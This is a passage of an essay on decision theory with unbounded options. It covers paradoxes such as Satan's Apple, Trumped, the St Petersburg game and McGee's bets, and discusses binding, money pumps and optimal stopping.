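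In the game below 100, suppose she starts with 99 and can add decimals to get 99.9, 99.99 and so on, with 0.01 deducted from her payoff for each decimal. The first decimal adds 0.9 and the second adds 0.09, so both are worth adding. The third would add only 0.009, which is less than the deduction, so she should stop at 99.99, for a payoff of 99.97 after deductions.

| Cost of each decimal | Best answer | Utility after costs |
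|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.99 | 99.97 |
| 0.0001 | 99.9999 | 99.9995 |
| 0.000001 | 99.999999 | 99.999993 |
| Zero | None | Least upper bound of 100 |

As the cost shrinks, so does the most she could gain if further decimals became free. At 99.99 she could gain less than 0.01, and at 99.9999 less than 0.0001. By contrast, a player who has pressed a button a million times could still gain another million, or any larger amount, if further presses became safe.

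A penalty for naming larger numbers restores a best option only if it grows fast enough. Suppose the player speaks her number digit by digit, and each digit carries a 1% chance of death. An extra nine multiplies her payoff by at least ten and her chance of surviving by 0.99, so she should always add another. She should do so even if the chance of death per digit is 89%. At exactly 90%, a number made of *d* nines has an expected utility of 1 − 10<sup>−*d*</sup>, which approaches 1 but never reaches it, so she still has no best option. casebash's concession about our universe therefore holds if there is some age beyond which nobody can live, but a constant risk of dying mid-number would not be enough to support it.

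Penalizing the length of a program is even less effective. Suppose the player may submit a Turing machine of any size and loses an amount of utility that she can calculate from its number of states. Her net utility has no upper bound, however steeply the penalty rises. If her net utility never exceeded some number *M*, BB(*n*) would never exceed the penalty for *n* states plus *M*. We could then find out whether any *n*-state machine halts by running it for that many steps, but Turing proved that no general method can decide whether machines halt.

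### When the limit differs from the approximations

Dagon, another commenter on *The Number Choosing Game*, thought that casebash was handling infinity incorrectly. Dagon argued that one should always include costs and treat a costless choice as the limit of choices with smaller and smaller costs. casebash replied that the game's payoffs are well defined without any costs, and that an agent who is offered 100 units of utility for nothing should be able to accept without dividing the benefit by a cost of zero.

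Both ways of describing the game are legitimate, but they can give different answers. The philosopher of science John Norton explains why in *Approximation and Idealization* (2012). He uses "approximation" for an inexact description of a real system, and "idealisation" for a separate, often imaginary, system that is supposed to resemble the real one. People often create an idealisation by taking some quantity to zero or infinity. They then assume, sometimes wrongly, that whatever was true as the quantity approached its limit is also true of the system at the limit.

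One of his examples is geometrical. As we stretch a ball with a radius of 1 in one direction into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. If we stretch it infinitely far, it becomes an endless cylinder with a radius of 1, whose ratio is 2. The cylinder's ratio is therefore a poor guide to that of a very long ellipsoid.

The button game is similar. As the risk approaches zero, the expected utility of naming any particular number *n* approaches *n*, as in the original game. Every game with some risk has a best option, but the game with no risk has none. As the risk shrinks, the best numbers (100, 1,000 and 1,000,000) do not approach any number the player could name.

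So if a real agent has very small costs, it would be a mistake to set them to zero and conclude that she has no best option. It would also be a mistake to argue that the costless game must have a best option because every game with a small risk has one. The limit does preserve some features. In the game below 100, the utilities in the last table approach 100, which is the least upper bound when decimals are free. An economist who ignored the cost of decimals would be almost right about how much utility the player can get, but wrong about whether she has a best option.

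### Agents with limited minds

An agent may have limits even if the imaginary game it plays has none. Stuart Armstrong, who described the 1 − *r* game, appeals to naturalism, the view that agents are part of the physical world. He treats people as roughly equivalent to machines that have finitely many states and can make random choices. If such a machine ever stops, there is an upper limit on how many choices it can be expected to make first, so its real option set is finite, though enormous.

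Suppose a machine counts upwards until it stops, with no random choices and no outside help. If it has a thousand possible states, then within a thousand steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. So it can't stop at a number much above a thousand. A Turing machine with the same number of states can run for longer before stopping because it can use its tape as extra memory.

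Randomness allows longer delays. A machine that tosses ten coins every second, and stops when they all land heads, will run for 1,024 seconds on average. Tossing more coins would make it run longer, but keeping track of them takes more states, so a fixed number of states still limits its average running time. Armstrong's argument depends on this limit. If the machine could set its chance of stopping each second to any number above zero, its average running time could be made arbitrarily long, and its option set would be infinite again.

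The limit has to be on the agent itself, because simple laws of nature are not enough. Gurkenglas, a commenter on *The Number Choosing Game*, first argued that no agent could name a number that takes longer to describe than its universe does, but then noticed a counterexample. A universe with very short laws could contain one agent for every whole number, each naming its own number, so no agent would be the best. Armstrong's argument avoids this problem because it starts with one agent and a fixed number of states. It therefore can't establish that casebash's celestial beings have a best option, since nothing limits the number of states they can have.

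An agent with finitely many options may also be unable to consider them all. Wedgwood's *The Predicament of Choice* (2017) starts from the fact that people can choose only options they have thought of. They can be irrational by deciding before they have considered enough options, or by continuing to search after they have. On Wedgwood's account, a rational agent is sensitive to whether searching further has a higher expected value than deciding now. This sensitivity has to be unconscious, because if she had to deliberate about whether to keep deliberating, she would also have to decide when to stop that second deliberation.

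When each decimal takes 0.01 off her payoff, the player can compare what the next decimal would add with what it would take away, and she does best by naming 99.99. Real searches are harder because she can only estimate what she might find. In the number game without deductions, she knows exactly what another step would bring, but the comparison doesn't help her because thinking of a larger number always improves her answer and takes nothing away. If she keeps searching whenever it seems worthwhile, she will never name a number.

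## What goes wrong when decisions follow one another without end?

A player who keeps searching for a larger number can have a good reason for every step and still end up with nothing. Arntzenius and colleagues describe several puzzles of this kind. In one of them, "Trumped", Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven, followed by Purgatory for ever, if he first spends tomorrow in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so Donald accepts. The next evening, as Donald is leaving Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he stays in Hell for another day. God repeats this offer every evening and Donald always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell.

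Suppose a day in Heaven adds 1 to Donald's utility, a day in Hell subtracts 1, and a day in Purgatory makes no difference.

| Deals accepted | Days in Hell | Days in Heaven | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| All | Endless | 0 | Below every number |

Each extra deal improves the total by 1, but accepting every deal is far worse than accepting none.

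Arntzenius and colleagues argue that Donald goes wrong by ignoring which later deals he will accept. The days in Heaven are worth something only if he eventually leaves Hell to enjoy them. Whether he should accept a particular deal depends on details that the story leaves out, such as what God does after a refusal.

Suppose the first refusal ends the offers, and Donald knows this. If he will refuse on some later evening, he should accept tonight, because he will then finish with a higher total. He should refuse tonight only if he would otherwise accept every later deal. But then he would choose badly tomorrow by accepting, because he would have the same reason to refuse as he has tonight. So Donald can't both predict his later choices correctly and choose well every evening.

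In another of their puzzles, a bank makes Donald infinitely many offers between 12:00 and 1:00. At 12:00 it gives him ten roubles, numbered 1 to 10, on condition that he burns number 1. At 12:30 it gives him numbers 11 to 20, on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he holds, which is number 2. It makes a similar offer at 12:45, and so on. If he accepts *n* offers and then stops, he keeps 9*n* roubles. If he accepts them all, he has nothing at 1:00, because he has burned each rouble at a definite time before then.

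### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius and colleagues regard these two puzzles as a warm-up, since Donald could have avoided trouble by thinking ahead. Thinking ahead may not help in "Satan's Apple", where Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she wants. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. She likes apple but cares more about staying.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns utilities in the story. The first piece is half of the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Each piece has a utility equal to its fraction of the apple, and having to leave the Garden lowers Eve's utility by 10. Taking only the first *n* pieces gives her 1 − 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>, so ten pieces give her about 0.999. Taking them all gives her 1 − 10 = −9.

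Satan advises Eve to consider one piece at a time. If she takes only finitely many of the others, she can safely add this one. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will have to leave anyway, and taking this one gives her a little more apple. Either way she does better by taking the piece, and the same is true of every piece.

If Eve must choose all her pieces at once, this advice is easy to resist, because her options are whole sets of pieces and the set of all the pieces is a bad option. Arntzenius and colleagues explain why the advice sounds right by comparing it with a choice among finitely many outfits, where there is a best one. If someone's green trousers go better than any others with everything else she could wear, her best outfit must include them, because otherwise she could improve it by changing her trousers. That argument relies on there being a best outfit, but Eve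 has no best set of pieces. She can improve any finite set by adding a piece, and every infinite set is worse than taking nothing.

Now suppose Satan offers the pieces one after another. In Meacham's version, Eve gets the first offer after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so the offers are over within two minutes. What she should do depends on how she thinks her choices are connected. If her first choice would lead her to make the same choice every time, she should refuse the first piece. But if she is sure that no choice will influence a later one, Satan's advice is correct each time, so she takes every piece and has to leave.

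Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality requires this of her. To make the conclusion easier to believe, they replace Eve with an infinite line of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 wants only what is best for Eve and can't affect the other advisers, so he should tell her to take piece 37. The same reasoning applies to every other adviser, so their combined advice ruins her even though none of them makes a mistake.

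This verdict assumes causal decision theory, in which an option's value depends on what it would cause. An evidential decision theorist also considers what a choice would be evidence of. If adviser 37 thinks the others reason as he does, his refusal would be evidence that they are refusing too, which would give him a reason to refuse.

A resolution wouldn't save Eve either. Even if she decides in advance to take a million pieces and no more, she can still change her mind when Satan offers the next one, and taking just that one would leave her better off.

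### Discontinuity at infinity

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this structure "discontinuity at infinity". Each choice in an infinite sequence looks reasonable, but the sequence converges to a limit choice whose utility is much lower than the limit of the utilities in the sequence.

In Eve's case, the plans "take the first piece", "take the first two" and so on converge to "take every piece". This means that, for any particular piece, all the plans from some point onwards include it. The plans' utilities of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on approach 1, but taking every piece has a utility of −9.

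Utility therefore isn't upper semicontinuous at the plan of taking everything, just as the shop owner's profit wasn't at £10. This is the only condition that fails, because an endless list of yes-or-no choices gives a compact set of plans. If Eve's utility didn't suddenly drop at any of these plans, she would have a best one.

The same structure makes sensible preferences look almost circular. Eve prefers taking nothing to taking everything, taking one piece to taking nothing, taking two to taking one, and so on. These plans converge to taking everything, the option at the start of the chain. But no finite part of the chain forms a circle, so her preferences are transitive.

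Rubio (2017), in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, finds this kind of problem in theology. Most philosophers and theologians now think that any world God might create could have been better. Rubio argues that some modest norms for such choices, combined with God's traditional attributes, have the paradoxical implication that no world is possible.

### Should the player go on speaking for ever?

Two commenters on *The Number Choosing Game* thought that a rational player should never finish her number. OrphanWilde argued that it never makes sense to stop. An anonymous reader agreed, because the player wants the highest possible utility and can always expect more if she continues.

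Suppose she says "nine" once a second and receives her number when she stops. The later she stops, the more she gets, with no upper limit. But as casebash replied, she gains utility only by finishing, so if she never stops she gets nothing, which is worse than saying "one" and stopping.

A reader called Slider identified the mistake. Continuing is an improvement only if she stops later. Slider compared her to a trader who wants wine and makes money by buying wheat for $5 and selling it for $10. To buy wine, he must give up his licence to deal in wheat. The licence is always worth more than the wine he could buy that day, but if he always keeps it for that reason, he never gets any wine.

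The anonymous reader replied that time in the game never ends, so we can never say that the endless speaker has lost. At every moment she could still stop and beat anyone who stopped earlier. That is true, but it only shows that stopping later is better than stopping earlier. We don't need a final moment to compare her plan with the others, because if she never stops, she never receives anything, just as Donald never spends a day in Heaven if he accepts every deal.

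Vallentyne (2001), in the first version of *Infinity in ethics*, discusses a similar case in which different people may make the decisions. The first person can produce one unit of value or postpone, the second two units or postpone, the third three, and so on. Once anyone produces value, nobody can produce any more. If each person aims for the most value, they all postpone and nobody produces anything. Settling for "enough" doesn't solve the problem on its own, because whenever producing *n* units is good enough, so is leaving the next person able to produce more. Vallentyne suggests that the solution is probably to judge whole strategies, which rules out "always postpone" because it produces nothing. However, this makes the morality of an act depend on the rule it belongs to, and some people think it should depend directly on the act's consequences.

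### The Unlimited Swap game

casebash's post also describes an Unlimited Swap game for two players. In *The Number Choosing Game*, one player starts with an item worth 1 unit of utility and the other with an item worth 2. The player with the less valuable item can accept it and end the game, or she can swap items. After a swap, the other player has the same choice. If they keep swapping for ever, neither gets anything.

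Unlike endless speaking, endless swapping can be a good plan, because it gets a player the item worth 2 if her opponent eventually gives in. But if both players follow this plan, the game never ends, although either could have ended it with 1 for herself and 2 for her opponent.

Suppose a player thinks there is a 50% chance that her opponent will never give in, and that if he does give in, it could be after any number of swaps. If she plans to give in after a fixed number of swaps, she gets 2 if he gives in first and 1 otherwise. Her expected utility is therefore 1 plus the chance that he gives in first, so it rises towards 1.5 the longer she plans to wait. But waiting for ever has an expected utility of only 0.5 × 2 = 1.

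More generally, if the chance of an endlessly patient opponent is *p*, the expected utility of a finite wait approaches 2 − *p* as the wait gets longer, while waiting for ever is worth 2 − 2*p*. So if *p* is greater than 0, some finite wait is better than waiting for ever, but there is no best finite wait. If *p* is 0, the discontinuity disappears and waiting for ever is best.

OrphanWilde proposed that the players split the extra unit and leave. This would help only if they could enforce the agreement. Otherwise, the player with the better item has no reason to share once the game is over.

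### Can binding solve the problem?

Binding oneself means committing now to a whole sequence of later choices, without being able to reconsider. If Eve can bind herself to take the first million pieces and no others, she can stay in the Garden. Donald could bind himself to leave Hell after a hundred days. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that agents who can't bind themselves may suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

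Binding lets Eve avoid disaster, but it doesn't make any finite plan the best one. She could have bound herself to take a million and one pieces, or a million and two. She still has to choose from an endless series of better and better plans, as in the number game.

The commitment must also be extremely reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with pointing out that even a tiny chance of failure can matter. Suppose Eve binds herself to refuse all the remaining pieces, but at each offer she has an independent 1 in 10 million chance of taking the piece anyway. Over infinitely many offers, the probability that she takes infinitely many pieces is 1.

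Arntzenius and colleagues deny that Eve's sequence of choices can be irrational when no single choice is. People make particular decisions at particular times, they argue, so a norm that applied only to whole sequences could not motivate them. They test this view on Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent every time. He always says "0" and wins nothing. They think Fred was irrational if he could have improved his chances by forming an intention at the start to keep saying "1". If he couldn't form such an intention, he made no irrational decision.

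### Objections to binding

Meacham thinks this is too easy a defense of decision theory. He attributes a "Binding Principle" to Arntzenius and colleagues: if a theory of choice has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. They confirmed to him that this was their position.

He objects that an agent who can bind herself has extra options, so she faces a different decision from Eve's. Perhaps Eve would do well in that other situation, but this doesn't make causal decision theory's verdict in her actual situation any more acceptable.

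Willpower alone wouldn't help an agent who always follows the theory. If Eve planned to stop after a million pieces, taking the next one would still be the better choice under the theory, so she could stop only by abandoning it. Meacham concludes that when Arntzenius and colleagues say binding helps, they must mean that an agent who can bind herself has extra options.

He compares their principle to a defence of causal decision theory in the Death in Damascus puzzle. A man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, is waiting in the city where she expects him. Whichever city he chooses, he then has reason to think the other would be safer. If he could toss a coin whose result Death couldn't predict, he would have a 50% chance of survival. But that doesn't excuse the theory's bad advice when he has no such coin.

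Meacham allows that a theory isn't at fault if no rule could have avoided the result without binding. But he thinks that some rules could have saved Eve. One is his "cohesive decision theory", on which an agent does what she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the start. It gives each complete strategy *S* the score

Σ *P*<sub>0</sub>(*w* : *S*) × *U*<sub>0</sub>(*w*),

where the sum runs over all the ways *w* that the world might be. *P*<sub>0</sub>(*w* : *S*) is her initial probability for *w* on the supposition that she follows *S*, and *U*<sub>0</sub>(*w*) is her initial utility for *w*. She then carries out her part of the highest-scoring strategy, even if another act now has a higher expected utility.

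Eve has no highest-scoring strategy. When there is no best option but there is a least upper bound, Meacham permits any option within a tiny margin of that bound, so she may stop after some large number of pieces. But she may also take the next piece, because another near-best strategy includes it. The same is true of every later piece, so she could take them all without making a forbidden choice. Meacham says only that his rule doesn't require her to bring about the disaster. He adds that rules from Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen do require her to stop if she has already planned to.

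Cohesive decision theory also has drawbacks, which Meacham acknowledges. An alcoholic may enjoy the atmosphere of a bar but expect to start drinking if she goes there. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go, even though she doesn't believe she will carry out the rest of the strategy.

Arntzenius and colleagues had already argued that changing the meaning of rationality to escape the puzzles would be ad hoc. They prefer to accept that in some situations agents do worse because they are rational. Meacham's objection doesn't refute that position, but it shows that an agent can avoid Eve's fate without binding herself if she follows a different rule.

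Bartha and colleagues also worry that if we accept the binding solution, any norm against taking every piece must apply only to agents who can bind themselves. Two women with the same preferences could then take the same pieces, and we would have to call only one of them irrational.

They also consider whether Eve could solve the problem by deliberating, adjusting her beliefs about what she will do as she works out what she should do. Let *q<sub>n</sub>* be her probability of taking piece *n* if she has taken all the earlier ones. For this calculation, the disaster is taking every piece. If she takes piece *n*, her probability of disaster is *q*<sub>*n*+1</sub> × *q*<sub>*n*+2</sub> × …, the product of the later probabilities. When this product is close to 1, refusing piece *n* looks better and she lowers *q<sub>n</sub>*. When it is 0, taking the piece looks better and she raises *q<sub>n</sub>*.

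Bartha and colleagues prove that her beliefs can settle only if every *q<sub>n</sub>* is exactly 0 or 1. Even then, her beliefs may not match what she should do. Suppose she is certain that she will refuse piece 5, and that she would refuse piece 9 if she got that far. Taking piece 5 would then be safe, so she should take it. Her certainty that she will refuse it persists only because the updating rule never changes a probability of exactly 0.

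### Dutch books and money pumps

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. Philosophers often treat vulnerability to a Dutch book as a sign of irrationality. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that it is not such a sign when the set contains infinitely many bets.

In one of their examples, God is about to choose one planet from an endless numbered list. The archangel Gabriel thinks every planet is equally likely, so he gives each an infinitesimal chance, smaller than any ordinary positive number. Satan offers him one bet for each planet. On bet *n*, Gabriel pays $2 if God chooses planet *n* and otherwise receives 1/2<sup>*n*</sup> dollars. Each bet is almost certain to win, so Gabriel accepts them all. But exactly one must lose, which costs him $2, and he wins less than $1 in total on the others, so he is certain to lose more than $1 overall.

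Gabriel can consistently accept each bet on its own and reject the whole set, which he can work out guarantees a loss. The usual objection is that judging each bet favourable commits him to judging the whole set favourable. This is plausible with finitely many bets, because if each bet improves any collection he adds it to, he can add them one at a time and improve the total at every step. But adding bets one at a time never reaches the complete infinite set. Similarly, Eve is right to think that each piece of apple improves any collection of other pieces, and this doesn't commit her to thinking that she should take them all.

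If this is right, infinite Dutch books can't show that a rational agent's utilities must have an upper limit, even though agents with unlimited utilities are vulnerable to some of them, such as a set of bets devised by Vann McGee. They also can't show that probabilities must be countably additive. Under that rule, the chance that one of an infinite list of incompatible events will happen equals the sum of their separate chances. Gabriel's probabilities violate it. Arntzenius and colleagues leave open how much force Dutch books have in finite cases.

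Eve is also vulnerable to a money pump, as Bartha and colleagues point out. Suppose she starts committed to taking every piece. A trader offers to change her plan to taking nothing, for a fee worth 1 unit of utility to her. She accepts, because the change raises her utility from −9 to 0 before the fee. He then offers to add the pieces one at a time, charging half of what each is worth to her. Every trade is an improvement, but after infinitely many trades she is again committed to taking every piece and has paid fees worth 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 units.

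The usual defence of transitivity, the money pump argument, relies on a similar series of trades, but Eve's preferences aren't circular and have no obvious defect. Bartha and colleagues conclude that if binding and the other proposed solutions fail, money pump arguments are invalid, because being open to exploitation doesn't show that an agent is irrational. A defender of transitivity could reply that a trader needs only three swaps to exploit an agent with circular preferences, but would then have to restrict money pump arguments to finite sequences of trades, much as Arntzenius and colleagues restrict Dutch books.

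Bales, in *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, defends causal decision theory without relying on binding. Critics object that the theory leads Eve to make a sequence of choices she knows is worse than another she could have made. But whatever sequence she follows, she could have followed a better one, so by that standard stopping after a million pieces would be irrational too. Condemning only the sequences that leave her worse off than when she started would give her starting point special importance, and Bales sees no reason to do that.

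His argument shows that the existence of a better sequence can't by itself make Eve's choices irrational. But it doesn't explain away the difference in size between the losses. She falls short of the least upper bound by less than 0.001 if she stops after ten pieces, and by 10 if she takes them all.

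## What changes when chance enters and utility has no upper limit?

Eve knows exactly what each plan would bring her, but in another game from *The Number Choosing Game*, the outcome depends on chance. The player starts with 100 units of utility and may toss a fair coin as many times as she likes. Each head triples what she has, and a tail leaves her with nothing.

Each further toss gives her an even chance of tripling her current total or losing it all, which on average leaves her with 1.5 times that total. A plan to stop after *n* heads therefore has an expected utility of 100 × 1.5<sup>*n*</sup>.

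| Planned tosses | Chance of keeping anything | Utility if she succeeds | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Certain | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 300 | 150 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 900 | 225 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 5,904,900 | 5,767 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 348,678,440,100 | 332,526 |
| Endless | 0 | – | 0 |

Adding one more toss always improves the plan, so no plan is best. But if she never stops, she will eventually get a tail with probability 1. Like Eve's plans, hers keep improving but converge to a disastrous one. Unless she can bind herself to a fixed number of tosses, she has the same reason to continue after every head, so she will continue until she loses.

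The button game had a best answer because each press added only one unit but risked her whole total. Here each success multiplies the total, so the possible gain grows as fast as the possible loss.

The utilities already reflect her attitude to risk, so the risk is no further reason against ten tosses, even though she will almost certainly end up with nothing. If ending up with nothing has utility 0, then saying that one outcome is worth three times as much to her as another means that she would prefer any chance above 1 in 3 of the better outcome, and otherwise nothing, to the certainty of the other. A critic could reply that no sensible person has preferences like these, or that expected utility is the wrong guide when the chances are tiny. casebash sets this worry aside by assuming that the player won't object to "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs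 everything else.

### When is there a best time to stop?

Mathematicians have studied when to stop since the Second World War, when Abraham Wald worked on how much data to collect before accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, Thomas Ferguson describes the problem as choosing when to act, based on random observations that arrive one after another, to maximise an expected payoff or minimise an expected cost. For example, a firm might be deciding when to replace a machine.

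Let *Y<sub>n</sub>* be the payoff from stopping after *n* steps, and *Y*<sub>∞</sub> the payoff from never stopping. Two standard conditions together guarantee a best stopping rule:

- *The hindsight condition.* Imagine a player who could see the future and stop at the most profitable moment. Her expected payoff must be finite. In symbols, E[sup *Y<sub>n</sub>*] < ∞.
- *The waiting condition.* With probability 1, the payoffs from stopping later and later must not stay above the payoff from never stopping, or keep returning above it, by any fixed margin. In symbols, lim sup *Y<sub>n</sub>* ≤ *Y*<sub>∞</sub>.

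*Optimal Stopping Under General Dependence Conditions* (Longnecker, 1983) uses conditions of this kind to prove that a best stopping time exists when the payoff is the size of a running total divided by a predetermined number that grows over time. Part of the proof shows that the expected value of the largest payoff is finite.

In the coin game, the waiting condition holds because a tail eventually reduces the player's total to nothing, which is also what she gets by never stopping. The hindsight condition fails because a player who could see the future would have an infinite expected payoff. She would stop just before the first tail, with a 1/2 chance of stopping with 100, a 1/4 chance of stopping with 300, a 1/8 chance of stopping with 900, and so on. These contribute 50, 75, 112.5 and ever larger amounts to her expected payoff.

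Failing a condition doesn't prove that there is no best rule, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In this game, though, we can show directly that there is none. Ferguson's chapter *Applications. Markov Models* covers problems in which the payoff depends only on the current state, where it is enough to consider rules that depend only on that state. Here the state is the player's total, so each such rule is a number of heads to aim for, and aiming for one more is always better.

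The number games, which fail in different ways, can also become stopping problems if the player says her answer step by step and gets nothing unless she finishes.

| Game | Hindsight condition | Waiting condition |
|---|---|---|
| Triple or nothing | Fails | Holds |
| Say "nine" until you stop | Fails | Fails |
| Say 99, then add nines after the decimal point | Holds | Fails |

The last game satisfies the hindsight condition because no payoff reaches 100. Its problem comes entirely from the gap between stopping very late, which yields almost 100, and never stopping, which yields nothing.

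### Naming a number at random

In the game below 100, letting chance pick a number doesn't help a player who can't find a best one. Whatever number comes up is less than 100, so the average is also less than 100. If the average is 99.9, she would do better to simply name 99.95. For any random method, there is a definite number that beats it.

Randomising looks more promising in the original number game. Suppose the player tosses a coin until it lands heads and then names 2<sup>*k*</sup>, where *k* is the number of tosses. She names 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility contributes 1 to her expected utility, so the total is infinite, even though she always names a finite number.

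This is the St Petersburg game, which Bernoulli discussed in 1738. He argued that money matters less to the rich, which can explain why people won't pay a fortune to play for ducats. That explanation doesn't work here because the prizes are already in units of utility.

The player's method is still not a best option, even though its expected utility is infinite and no option can have a higher one. It is dominated by using the same coin and naming 2<sup>*k*</sup> + 1, which also has infinite expected utility but gives her one unit more however the coin lands. Adding another unit dominates that method too. Expected utility also fails to distinguish between playing the St Petersburg game for certain and having a 1% chance of playing it, since both have infinite expected utility.

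So randomising doesn't give her a best option in either game. If a method of randomising has a finite average, she does better by naming a definite number larger than that average. If the average is infinite, she does better by adding 1 to every result.

### A ticket with no fair price

The St Petersburg game causes further trouble for an agent who merely owns a ticket to play it. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, imagine Lin, who values every dollar equally however many she has. (This Russell is the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell, not Stuart Russell.) A shortened game that paid nothing unless heads came up within *n* tosses would be worth exactly *n* dollars to her. The full game is better than every shortened one, so it is worth more to Lin than any finite amount of money.

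However, the ticket always pays a finite amount. If Lin had something worth more than any finite amount of money, such as true love, she would certainly lose by trading it for the ticket. So nothing she could trade, whether money or anything else, is worth exactly as much as the ticket. Infinite or otherwise exotic utilities don't help, because any guaranteed outcome would still be better or worse than the ticket.

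Lin then sees an advertisement from someone offering to swap a ticket for a separate St Petersburg game, plus $100, for hers. The journey costs only $50, so she sets off. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has turned out to be worth $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite amount, including $116, so she keeps it and goes home, having wasted $50. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had turned out to be worth, so she was certain to end up worse off than if she had stayed at home.

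Lin can lose money even if she foresees her change of mind. Russell and Isaacs describe a variant in which she will learn the value of her ticket and can then swap it for the other one, this time paying $100 herself. She knows that any finite value will disappoint her and make her swap, so she pays $50 to avoid learning it. She could have learned the value, kept her ticket and saved the $50.

These mistakes violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose that exactly one of a list of events will happen, each with some positive probability. If an agent would consider B at least as good as A whichever event she learned had happened, she should consider B at least as good as A now. If she would also strictly prefer B after at least one of the events, she should strictly prefer B now. The decision theorist Leonard Savage endorsed this principle for finite lists,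 and the new version extends it to infinite ones. Lin can't satisfy it, because she would prefer the other ticket whatever she learned her own was worth, and the same is true with the tickets reversed. The principle would therefore require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

### McGee's bets

Vann McGee used a different set of gambles to argue that a rational agent's utilities must have an upper limit. Arntzenius and colleagues present these gambles as bets on a coin tossed until it lands tails. Suppose each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

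| Bet | Lose | Win | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $9 if on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if on toss 2 | $21 if on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if on toss 3 | $45 if on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

The table continues for ever. After the first bet, a loss is twice as likely as a win, but the prize is always slightly more than twice the stake, so every bet is favourable. The first *k* bets together have an expected gain of 2 − 1/2<sup>*k*</sup> dollars.

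Someone who takes all the bets loses $1 for certain. If tails first comes on toss 2, for example, she wins $9 on bet 2 and loses $10 on bet 3. She also ends up $1 down if tails first comes on any other toss, and if tails never comes she loses $1 on the first bet.

The expected gain from a large number of bets comes from a rare jackpot. With ten bets, she has a 511 in 512 chance of losing $1. She has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning $3,069, which happens if tails first comes up on toss 10, and otherwise she breaks even. Each extra bet makes the jackpot larger and less likely. If she takes every bet, there is no last bet to pay a jackpot, so she is left with only the $1 loss.

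Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that there is no best set of bets. The expected gain from a finite set can approach $2 but never reach it. For some infinite sets, the expected gain is undefined. If someone takes only the odd-numbered bets, the possible results contribute 1.5, −2.5, 2.625, −2.875 and so on to the average, and the running total never converges. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that there may be no answer to how such a set compares with the others.

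Statisticians have met the same difficulty in problems about when to stop searching. Ferguson and Klass point out that excluding rules whose expected payoff is undefined seems to imply that every other rule is better, however bad it is. They ask what sum of money would be better than a random amount drawn from a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so common that it has no average. They suggest that answering this would require extending standard utility theory.

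### Yudkowsky and Krishnaswami

Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed McGee's argument in *Trust in Bayes* (2008). He observed that the value of taking every bet isn't the limit of the values of taking finitely many, so he saw no reason why the rational decision about the infinite set of bets should be the limit of the rational decisions about finite sets.

Yudkowsky also proposed what he considered a better version, with bets that risk $1 to win $6, $6 to win $20, $20 to win $56, and so on. The odds give each bet an expected gain of exactly $1, so the first *n* bets have an expected gain of *n* dollars. Someone who takes them all either loses $1 or breaks even. Eight years before casebash's post, he compared this to letting someone pick any positive whole number and receive that many dollars. He thought it absurd to conclude from such a game that there must be an upper limit on how much a rational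 agent cares about anything.

Krishnaswami replied that Yudkowsky had missed the point. People assess bets one at a time by their expected value, which is reliable only if the expected value of a whole collection of bets equals the sum of the separate expected values. In McGee's example, the separate values add up to $2, but the collection is worth −$1. According to Krishnaswami, limiting utility makes the two equal again, and an agent who rejects the limit can no longer rely on ordinary decision theory.

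Yudkowsky called the limit on utility a hack that "doesn't even solve anything". Suppose an agent's utility can't exceed $1, and someone offers her 50 cents today, 75 cents if she waits until tomorrow, 87.5 cents if she waits another day, and so on. The offer improves each day, but if she always waits she gets nothing. Yudkowsky said that in McGee's case he could accept an enormous finite number of bets. He admitted that he would then fail to maximise, but wrote that there is "no optimal plan in this case, any more than there's a largest integer".

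Krishnaswami's answer to the daily offers was that if the agent also values later rewards less, waiting another day eventually isn't worthwhile. For example, if each day's delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, the offers are worth 50 cents, 67.5 cents, about 70.9 cents and about 68.3 cents, so she should wait two days. But an agent who doesn't discount the future isn't obviously irrational, and discounting can't help with a choice she makes all at once, such as naming a number below 100.

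Krishnaswami and Yudkowsky were partly arguing about different things. Krishnaswami was right that bet-by-bet reasoning fails without some restriction, and Yudkowsky was right that an agent can notice this and choose among whole sets of bets instead. Choosing this way keeps the agent from a certain loss, but she has to give up the convenient rule of accepting every favourable bet.

### The case for a limit on utility

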